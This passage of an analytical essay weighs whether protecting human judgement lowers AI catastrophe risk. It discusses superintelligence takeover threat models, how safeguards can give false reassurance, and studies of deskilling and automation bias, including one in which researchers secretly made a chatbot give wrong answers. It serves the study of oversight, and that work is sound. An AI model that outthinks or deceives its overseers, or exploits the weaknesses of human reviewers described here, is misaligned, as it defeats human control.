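The formula leaves out any harm the safeguard causes. For example, enhanced people might speed up AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced group in charge of building superintelligence. The formula also counts a prevented failure as a prevented catastrophe. If reviewers stop one dangerous system and a rival company releases a similar one a year later, they have delayed the danger by a year.

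The factors also affect one another. Suppose someone thinks the doubtful and hopeful cases are equally likely. Averaging the two results gives a reduction of 1.9 points, but averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives only 1.3. The second figure is too low because the favourable values occur together. In a slow-moving crisis, more depends on human decisions and people have more time to improve them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying risk factors as a universal rule because their relevance differs from route to route. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but uses the multiplication sign only to show that the three interact.

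The formula doesn't fit gradual catastrophes well. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms erode economic and political structures until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative route might involve thousands of minor decisions, with no single failure to prevent. Weak thinking would then be an existential risk factor, Ord's term for something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, but the size of its effect would still be unknown.

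### The distance to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that differences in capability among humans are tiny compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, their answer is a flat no. They argue that an augmented human could no more compete with a superintelligence than a horse fitted with the machinery of 1908 could have competed with Ford's Model T. They also argue that a brain implant wouldn't close the gap, because if it let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

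MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. While the hospital engineer spends ten minutes reviewing a plan, such a system could do about 69 days of thinking. A gifted colleague who needed only five minutes would cut this to 35 days, but that would hardly improve anyone's chances. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow the system down, but reviewing a plan requires no experiment. If this picture is right, *p* is close to zero for every programme once a hostile superintelligence exists.

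Some people argue that because the slowest and sharpest people have nearly the same brain, human ability must occupy a narrow band that AI will cross almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this reasoning because similar designs can perform very differently. A car with a cut fuel line won't run, though it is nearly identical to one that does. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions another assumption, that all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. A system might be far better than people at mathematics and worse at noticing that a customer is joking, and overseers could use such weaknesses. These objections make it less certain that AI will quickly surpass people, but they don't help against a system that is better at everything relevant to winning a conflict.

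A better reply for defenders is that people have to build a superintelligence before it can outthink them, so human thinking may matter most in the years before it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. They want to augment humans despite the gap, and in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* they suggest that smarter people could also lower the risk through treaties, professional rules and social norms. According to a Lawfare review of their book, the danger of extinction depends on three open questions, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every challenge to future AI systems and have to start some preparation now.

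Less capable systems can also cause serious trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a limited system becomes hard to control if companies deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. Such a system is not too clever for an alert, practised overseer, so the overseer's tiredness or lack of practice could be the deciding weakness.

The timing reply succeeds, but it limits what the safeguard can achieve. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone. On that view, preserving today's abilities could help people decide to stop building dangerous AI, but would not be enough for them to work out how to build AI safely. Enhancing those abilities might be enough, but only after the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

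### When safety makes the fall worse

A more surprising objection is that a partly effective safeguard can do harm because it works. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so handing it over could turn a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

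1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to give up, though they find all the usual ways of avoiding the conclusion difficult. They doubt that safety can improve faster than danger grows, partly because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people such as programmers and regulators. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random.

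An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that without good reviewers, the first major AI failure would kill 20,000 people. Good reviewers catch the early faults, so companies build stronger systems, and the first major failure would then kill two million. If the reviewers had a 30% chance of preventing any such failure, the expected number of deaths would still rise to 1.4 million. They would need a 99% chance to keep it at 20,000.

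The argument applies to some uses of human thinking but not others. When the hospital engineer corrects an agent's small mistakes, she makes it look dependable, and her employer may respond by giving it more hospitals to run. If she uses the same judgement to say that the agent should have less access, she is trying to reduce its power. A legislator who votes to halt a dangerous line of research does this on a larger scale. Such decisions lower the expected power of AI at its first failure, so the third premise is false of them.

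Skills can also reduce the harm a failure causes. A hospital whose staff can still work from paper records will lose fewer patients when its AI fails, however powerful the AI is. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent and mitigate harm, and compare them to handles fixed to a mountain, which help a climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. They exempt measures that don't make the thing they protect against more dangerous, such as sterilising surgical instruments. Good public reasoning about medicine and voting falls mostly under this exemption.

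The first premise is open to doubt too. If failure is certain as long as AI keeps growing more powerful, the obvious response is to stop the growth, and people would need good judgement to agree to do that. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is therefore a serious objection to human oversight that exists to keep deployment going, which companies are more likely to pay for, but a much weaker objection to oversight with the power to refuse deployment.

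### What else the money could do

A safeguard that works can still be a bad choice if the same money would reduce risk more elsewhere. Suppose that spending $100 million on training overseers would cut existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, while spending it on inspecting data centres would cut it by 0.05. Choosing the training would then leave the risk 0.03 points higher than choosing the inspections. These figures are invented, and no one has real ones.

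Political attention may be scarcer than money. A minister who spends a year on digital literacy in schools may feel they have done enough about AI safety. A proposal to halt AI research could also lose allies if its supporters linked it to genetic enhancement, which many people oppose. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two, telling readers that they can reject enhancement and still work together to stop superintelligence.

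The objection is weaker when the money would never have gone to AI safety, such as what schools already spend on teaching reasoning and hospitals on training staff. A shortage of good judgement also limits what some AI safety spending can achieve. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme could solve alignment, because too few experts can recognise a good solution and there are strong incentives to oversell bad ones. Better judgement would help, but the field needs a few exceptional experts, and a general programme to protect the public's thinking would probably produce few of them.

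### False reassurance

A safeguard can also increase risk if people overestimate how well it works. For example, an AI company might test its human reviewers every week and publish their excellent scores, and a regulator might let the company connect its system to the electricity grid because of those scores. If no reviewer could detect the system's dangerous errors, the tests would have made the public less safe even though every score was accurate.

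Cappelen and colleagues describe a related effect, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous sooner. MIRI suspects that some companies' alignment work already serves as a "fig leaf" against regulation. Trained reviewers would be an even more convenient fig leaf, because human review is easier to understand than a technical evaluation.

A safeguard could do more harm than good if it reassured companies and governments enough that they took more risks. In the doubtful case, where the safeguard removes 2.5% of the baseline risk, this would happen if their behaviour raised the baseline from 10% to more than about 10.3%. In the hopeful case, the baseline would have to rise above 15.6%. False reassurance is therefore a much stronger objection to weak safeguards than to strong ones, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind they have. Publishing the errors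 that reviewers miss, and the kinds they cannot detect, would reduce the danger.

### Two replies from the defenders

Defenders can reply that hardly any AI safety measure has been proven to prevent catastrophe, so critics who dismiss every unproven measure would have to dismiss most of the field. In 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence, it admitted that it had no solution for steering such a system and that existing methods relied on people's ability to supervise AI. It disbanded the team ten months later.

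This reply rules out a double standard, but one unproven measure can still be more promising than another. A program that blocks an agent from deleting records until it has counted the copies relies on a short chain of assumptions, most of which engineers can test in an afternoon. Better public reasoning relies on a far longer chain, though its defenders could narrow the difference by testing the intermediate steps, such as whether trained reviewers refuse unsafe plans when a manager presses them to approve.

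Defenders also appeal to defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends this and measures progress in "nines" of reliability, each of which cuts the chance of failure tenfold. In the hopeful case, risk falls by only 36%, so it would take about five independent layers of that strength to gain one nine. Human judgement might well be one of the five. But the layers would have to fail for different reasons, and a reviewer who relies on an AI-written summary can fail for the same reason as the AI.

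The other reply is that less evidence is needed to justify cheap insurance. Householders insure against fires they don't expect. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has only a 1% chance of achieving even the doubtful case's reduction of 0.25 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 200,000 lives, at $5,000 each. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses reasoning that favours such bets, in which a decision-maker first assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could save it.

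The arithmetic is correct, and it rules out the view that nobody should act until the whole chain is proven. But it would also justify almost any project that claims it might prevent extinction. Even if the chance of success were one in 10,000, the cost would be $500,000 per life, which is still less than rich countries often spend to save one. The calculation also assumes that the programme can't increase the risk. Fire insurance makes sense partly because the policy doesn't start fires. This programme could create false reassurance or speed up AGI research, which could turn a small expected benefit into a small expected harm, multiplied by the same eight billion people.

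The insurance reply therefore works best for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful in ordinary life. Scheduled breaks and planted test errors for overseers qualify, because they would help staff catch more everyday mistakes, which could save an employer much of what the measures cost. Strong intelligence amplification is harder to defend as insurance, because it would be expensive and slow and might speed up AGI.

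## Does using AI weaken human thinking?

The link about keeping human capacities is the easiest of the four to test. Several teams have given some people an AI assistant and others none, then tested everyone without it. People who had let the assistant do the work usually did worse. But most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people lost, or never gained, competence at one kind of task.

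### Ten minutes with an answer machine

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, wrong answers carried no penalty, and people could skip any problem. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

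The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third used reading-comprehension questions with 201. The table shows how people did on the final three questions, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or a minimum standard.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
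| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. For correct answers, *d* was 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. A *d* of 0.20 is small. If scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the control group would beat a random AI user about 56% of the time at that *d*, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

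The repeat is the more trustworthy of the two fraction experiments. In the original, people had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems to stay in the analysis, and AI users could meet that standard by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only six of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak students. In the repeat, Liu and colleagues tested everyone without AI first and used that score instead. The effect fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

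The harm also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the repeat, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The remaining 12% said they had not used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so the most likely explanation is that people who turn down help are more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of people who ask for hints. The groups did about equally well on the initial test, but that test had only three easy problems. Liu and colleagues warn that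 this comparison may not show cause and effect.

The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone then feels harder. This effect could build up over years of use or wear off within hours. The experiments don't show which, because people took the test immediately afterwards. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), a news agency report in the South China Morning Post, described the results as diminishing "in the long run", but the study did not measure long-term effects. The study was still under peer review when the report appeared in July 2026.

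### Learning to program with an assistant

Overseers are more likely to need to read code than to do fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to build two small features with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

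The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, an effect size (*d*) of 0.74. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the control group's score, though accounts of the trial usually give it as "17%". The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, says the gap was widest on debugging questions. That is the most worrying detail for human oversight, because anyone reviewing an AI system's code has to recognise when it is wrong and work out why.

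Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% |
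| Started with a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This fits the idea that AI does little harm to people who keep thinking. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers, and it includes far fewer people.

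*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that people who copied more text into their prompts, or let more of the agent's changes through automatically, understood the code less well, after accounting for differences in background ability. A higher share of exploratory questions was associated with even poorer understanding than copying was. People can ask questions because they are engaged or because they are lost, so advice to "ask more questions" may not help everyone.

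In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, but argues that they don't necessarily learn less overall, because working faster lets them complete more tasks. About half of the AI users in the study spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and without them the AI group would have been 25% faster. A programmer who learns three-quarters as much from each task would learn as much overall by completing a third more tasks.

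That works for knowledge gained through exposure, such as familiarity with different parts of a large system, but less well for debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. A programmer who always hands errors to an assistant could finish twice as many tasks without getting that practice. Goedecke also agrees with a criticism that the participants had little incentive to learn the library. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible. Many employers say the same, so the instruction may make the trial more realistic.

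Working programmers may not delegate as completely as the lowest scorers did. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers on how their work differs with and without AI. With AI, they reported reading less documentation, stepping through less code with a debugger, having less deep focus, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. If they are right, their jobs still give them some of the practice that matters. But people are poor judges of how they spend their time, and someone who has stopped noticing bugs wouldn't report missing them.

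Not every study finds harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which access to a code generator did not damage learning among 69 people aged 10 to 17. With so few learners, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the second fraction experiment, but they would have been less likely to miss a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

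### A tutor that holds back

The school trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence about how to use AI, because the researchers decided which kind of assistant each pupil got. Nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, or with only their textbooks and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

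| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

The tutoring version prevented nearly all of the harm, so AI help doesn't have to damage learning. But Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used this version did far better in practice and then no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both kinds of AI were a great success. An employer who judges staff by the work they produce with AI could overestimate their skills in the same way.

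Other trials suggest that AI can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, while those who received no help improved by 1.85%. This result may differ from the school trial's because the Turkish pupils without AI could still consult a textbook.

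*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning system whose users gained more than people with an ordinary assistant (*d* = 0.56). The plausible range, 0.10 to 1.05, extends from a trivial benefit to a very large one. The system had no clear advantage over a chatbot acting as a teacher. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, found that an AI mentor could help them manage their own learning when its rules prohibited it from giving answers.

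A school can require students to use a tutor of this kind, but an adult at home can close it and open an ordinary chatbot. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study could ask for hints, but most asked for answers. The researchers expect friendlier tutoring modes or limits on use to help only slightly, if at all, and want developers to train AI systems for users' long-term ability as well as their immediate satisfaction. A company that did this could lose customers to rivals whose products simply answered the question.

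### When experienced doctors lose their assistant

All these trials are about learning something new. But people often fear that overseers will lose skills they already have, as the hospital engineer might after two years without moving a database herself. The evidence for this is more limited, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before they got an AI detection tool. For the next three months, they had the tool in a random selection of cases. In the cases without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, a drop of about a fifth.

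The random selection allows a fair comparison between cases with and without AI during the second period, which shows how much the tool helps. But to find out whether the doctors had got worse, the researchers had to compare the second period with the first, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The later patients might have been younger, for instance, in which case fewer of them would have had adenomas to find. The clinics might also have been busier. Nobody can rule out such changes, because no group of doctors went through the same six months without the tool.

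Researchers could get better evidence by introducing the tool at some randomly chosen clinics months before the others. They could also show every doctor the same recorded examinations before and after the tool is introduced, so that differences between patients would not affect the results.

Even if the drop was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to get worse at spotting adenomas. They may have been just as able to recognise one but searched less carefully because they were used to a machine that would alert them. Although the cause makes no difference to a patient whose growth was missed, it matters to a hospital trying to fix the problem. Doctors who had lost skill would need retraining, whereas a reminder that the tool is off might be enough to correct a habit.

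### Two famous but weaker studies

Press coverage of AI and the brain often relies on an experiment from the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to the summary in *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, the ChatGPT users had weaker connections between brain regions in the frequency bands associated with focused attention. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

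The lower activity in the recordings doesn't show damage, because someone who asks a chatbot for an essay is expected to show less activity when doing less of the writing. A better test of lasting harm came when people who had been using ChatGPT had to write without it and still showed weaker engagement. But only 18 of the 54 participants returned for that session, and the ChatGPT users had less practice at writing unaided in the experiment than the people they were compared with. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt", which suggests harm that builds up over time, but one session with 18 people can't establish that.

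Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* notes that there is hardly any data on how chatbots affect the brain. Studies that track brain activity often take three years or more to reach a journal, and most chatbots had been available for less time than that when the article appeared.

The other popular source is Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which offloading mental work had a correlation of −0.75 with critical thinking and 0.72 with AI use. Gerlich told Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, that offloading "mediated" the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking, which suggests a causal chain. But the survey measured everything only once. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and age or education could influence both AI use and critical thinking. Younger people in the survey used AI more and scored lower on critical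 thinking, while better-educated people scored higher.

The correlation is suspiciously large. Squaring −0.75 gives 0.56, so differences in offloading would account for more than half of the variation in critical thinking. Most influences on human ability, including years of schooling, are weaker than that. The correlation may be so large because the survey's questions about offloading and its measure of critical thinking partly captured the same thing, such as how much people see themselves as careful thinkers.

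Liu and colleagues later described Gerlich's survey and the colonoscopy study as correlational, and the MIT experiment and Shen and Tamkin's trial as small. The survey and the MIT experiment should carry little weight compared with the school trial.

### Are basic abilities at risk?

Losing skill at fractions or colonoscopy would be less alarming if the underlying abilities stayed intact. In July 2026, several news sites reported reassuring conclusions from a review by psychologists, the three-page article by Cash and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It is an expert argument based on selected research, not a systematic count of the evidence.

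Cash and colleagues expect that handing a skill entirely to AI will "almost certainly" hinder people from acquiring it, and that people who stop practising will lose some of what they had. But basic abilities such as working memory appear "stubbornly resistant to substantial change". Their main evidence is research on brain training, which finds that people who practise a memory game get better at that game but hardly improve at anything else. If months of practice can't strengthen working memory, they reason, a lack of practice may not weaken it much.

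The inference is sensible but not secure, because a trait that is hard to raise can still be easy to lower. No diet will make an adult taller, but a malnourished child may never reach full height. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly. They cite a 2018 analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, which estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. If years of effortful thinking at school can raise IQ, children who grow up with AI doing much of their thinking might miss some of that benefit. Cash and colleagues leave this question open, along with how decades of AI use affect adults.

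*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that habitual offloading may deplete cognitive reserve, the brain's ability to keep working well despite ageing or disease. This is plausible because people with more education and more demanding jobs tend to develop dementia later, but chatbots are too new for anyone to have observed this effect. The nearest comparison may be satellite navigation. *Cognitive Debt* cites research in which people who had used GPS more over their lives had slightly worse spatial memory, with correlations of about −0.2, and heavier users' spatial memory declined faster. People chose how much to use GPS, so these findings don't prove that it caused the decline, although *Cognitive Debt* presents them as proof. Spatial memory for routes is also closer to a skill than to general intelligence.

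The evidence so far supports worrying about particular skills much more than about thinking in general. This weakens the claim that AI will make whole populations less able to reason about AI policy, but it doesn't weaken the worry about the hospital engineer.

Persistence is a disposition, so Liu and colleagues' result could matter in any job if it holds up and carries over to other tasks. But in the larger and better-controlled fraction experiment, the overall effect on skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

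### What nobody knows yet

The longest follow-up in this research is 45 days, in a trial by André Barcaui that Dolan describes. College students researched a topic with a chatbot or by traditional methods, and those who had used the chatbot remembered significantly less at the follow-up. But forgetting material on one topic doesn't make someone worse at learning the next.

Longer use has not clearly produced different results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis that combines many studies, found no significant relationship between the length of an intervention and its effect on learning. This finding covers only the lengths that researchers have tried, all of which are shorter than a career.

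*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI use in how successive cohorts practise a demanding skill. It found that newer cohorts practise in a way consistent with relying on AI, and that the change did not come from established users adopting AI. But the analysis could not establish that AI caused the difference. If AI did cause it, the people most affected are those who never learned to practise without AI. Bainbridge foresaw this generational problem for industrial plants.

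Those generations probably also differ in how easily they can reverse the effects of relying on AI. Psychologists have known since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for nonsense syllables, that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. An experienced engineer who has grown rusty may recover with a short refresher course, while a beginner who always delegated would have to start from the beginning. None of the trials described here measured how quickly people recover after they stop relying on AI.

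The evidence on prevention is better, at least for beginners. In the school trial, a tutor that withheld answers protected learning almost completely. Cash and colleagues list refresher training for experienced workers, including how often they would need it, as an open question.

AI researchers have evidently paid little attention to whether AI weakens human thinking. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. About 10 of the 18,000 papers from 2025 concerned AI's effects on cognition and mental health, and none was about deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant papers, and psychologists publish elsewhere.

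### The trial that is missing

A trial that could settle the first link would follow people for about three years, at work, and test them without AI throughout. It would need beginners as well as experienced staff, because AI could prevent the former from learning and cause the latter to forget. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams or clinics, since colleagues share tools and habits, to one of four conditions:

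- ordinary AI assistance;
- an assistant that asks for the user's own attempt before giving an answer;
- ordinary AI assistance plus a fixed amount of practice without it, such as one day a fortnight;
- no AI for the first 18 months.

Every six months, everyone would take the same kinds of test. One would measure the skill the job requires, for example by asking programmers to find bugs that the researchers had planted in unfamiliar code. Others would measure working memory, reasoning and willingness to persist with a hard problem. Researchers would also record how well people worked with AI, because much better results might justify a small loss of unaided skill. In the final months, everyone would work without AI for several weeks. Researchers would measure how quickly they improved to see how reversible any loss was.

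The trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the second fraction experiment, and roughly 3,500 in each group to detect a change of one IQ point. Assigning teams instead of individuals would increase both numbers, though testing everyone at the start would reduce them.

The hardest part would be keeping one group from using AI. Few employers would give it up for 18 months while their competitors used it, and staff could still use chatbots on their phones. AI systems would also change so much in three years that the results might apply to products nobody still used.

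A cheaper version would let everybody use whatever AI they liked and randomise only who practises without it. It would show whether practice keeps people able to do the work alone, which the first link depends on, but it couldn't show how much harm AI does. A large hospital group or software company could start one with its existing staff.

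## Do abler people catch more AI errors?

Keeping people in practice makes AI safer only if practised people are better at noticing when an AI system is wrong. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving people AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and counting how often they reject the wrong advice. In most of these experiments, people who could do the task well alone rejected more of the wrong advice. They still accepted some of it, and in some studies they also rejected correct advice.

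### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, that used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments.

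| Condition | No AI | Correct AI | Faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with bonuses and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

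Trusting the chatbot was reasonable, since ordinary chatbots get far more than half of such puzzles right. That reliability may make the problem worse. Earlier research on automation found that people made more errors of this kind with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Intelligence helped somewhat in catching the chatbot's errors. Participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, those who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of solving a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong. Part of that advantage arose because people who reason well solve more puzzles anyway, so a better measure of catching errors is how much someone's success depended on the chatbot being right. Across all the experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times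 higher with a correct chatbot than with a faulty one. For someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, the ratio would still be about 11. People who enjoy effortful thinking also depended slightly less on the chatbot.

Bonuses and feedback had a larger effect. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% for everyone else. Their odds of solving a puzzle despite a faulty chatbot improved by about as much as the difference associated with two standard deviations of fluid intelligence in the first experiment. That is 30 IQ points, the low end of what advocates of strong intelligence amplification hope for. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in each experiment and a two-minute test measures intelligence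 poorly, but it suggests that employers could improve oversight cheaply by changing what they pay reviewers for and how soon reviewers learn of their mistakes.

Even so, people with bonuses and feedback did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot. When people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, those who consulted a faulty chatbot overruled it and found the right answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% without the time limit. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

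### Experts on familiar ground

Puzzles require no special knowledge, so they show little about professional skill. Medicine is a better test because researchers can give beginners and specialists the same cases.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists received written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Some of the estimates were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which radiologists scored real mammograms after seeing a score that supposedly came from an AI system.

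| Experiment | Readers | Accuracy, correct AI | Accuracy, wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Trainees in years 1–3 | 77% | 45% |
| Written cases | Trainees in years 4–5 | 91% | 89% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but wrong advice hardly affected the senior trainees, while it cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists by almost half. This is probably because the trainees' written cases were easier to check. They described what the scans showed, so anyone who knew the guidelines could work out what to do next. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has no such way to settle a disagreement with the AI. If this is right, expertise is most protective when experts have evidence they can recognise as decisive,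 such as the commands behind an agent's plan.

Other medical studies also found that AI errors misled more experienced people less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 63% of readings with or without AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

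Specialists also sometimes follow bad AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time its bad advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

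Professionals probably resist wrong advice better than the participants in most laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, people with relevant expertise did tasks that resembled their real work. Much of the evidence for strong bias came from online workers who had no stake in the result. But professionals' resistance may not extend far beyond their own field. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses a coding agent in an unfamiliar programming language.

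None of these studies could randomly assign people to be experts. The qualified radiographers, for instance, also trusted AI less than the students did, and distrust alone would lead them to reject more wrong advice.

### The price of distrust

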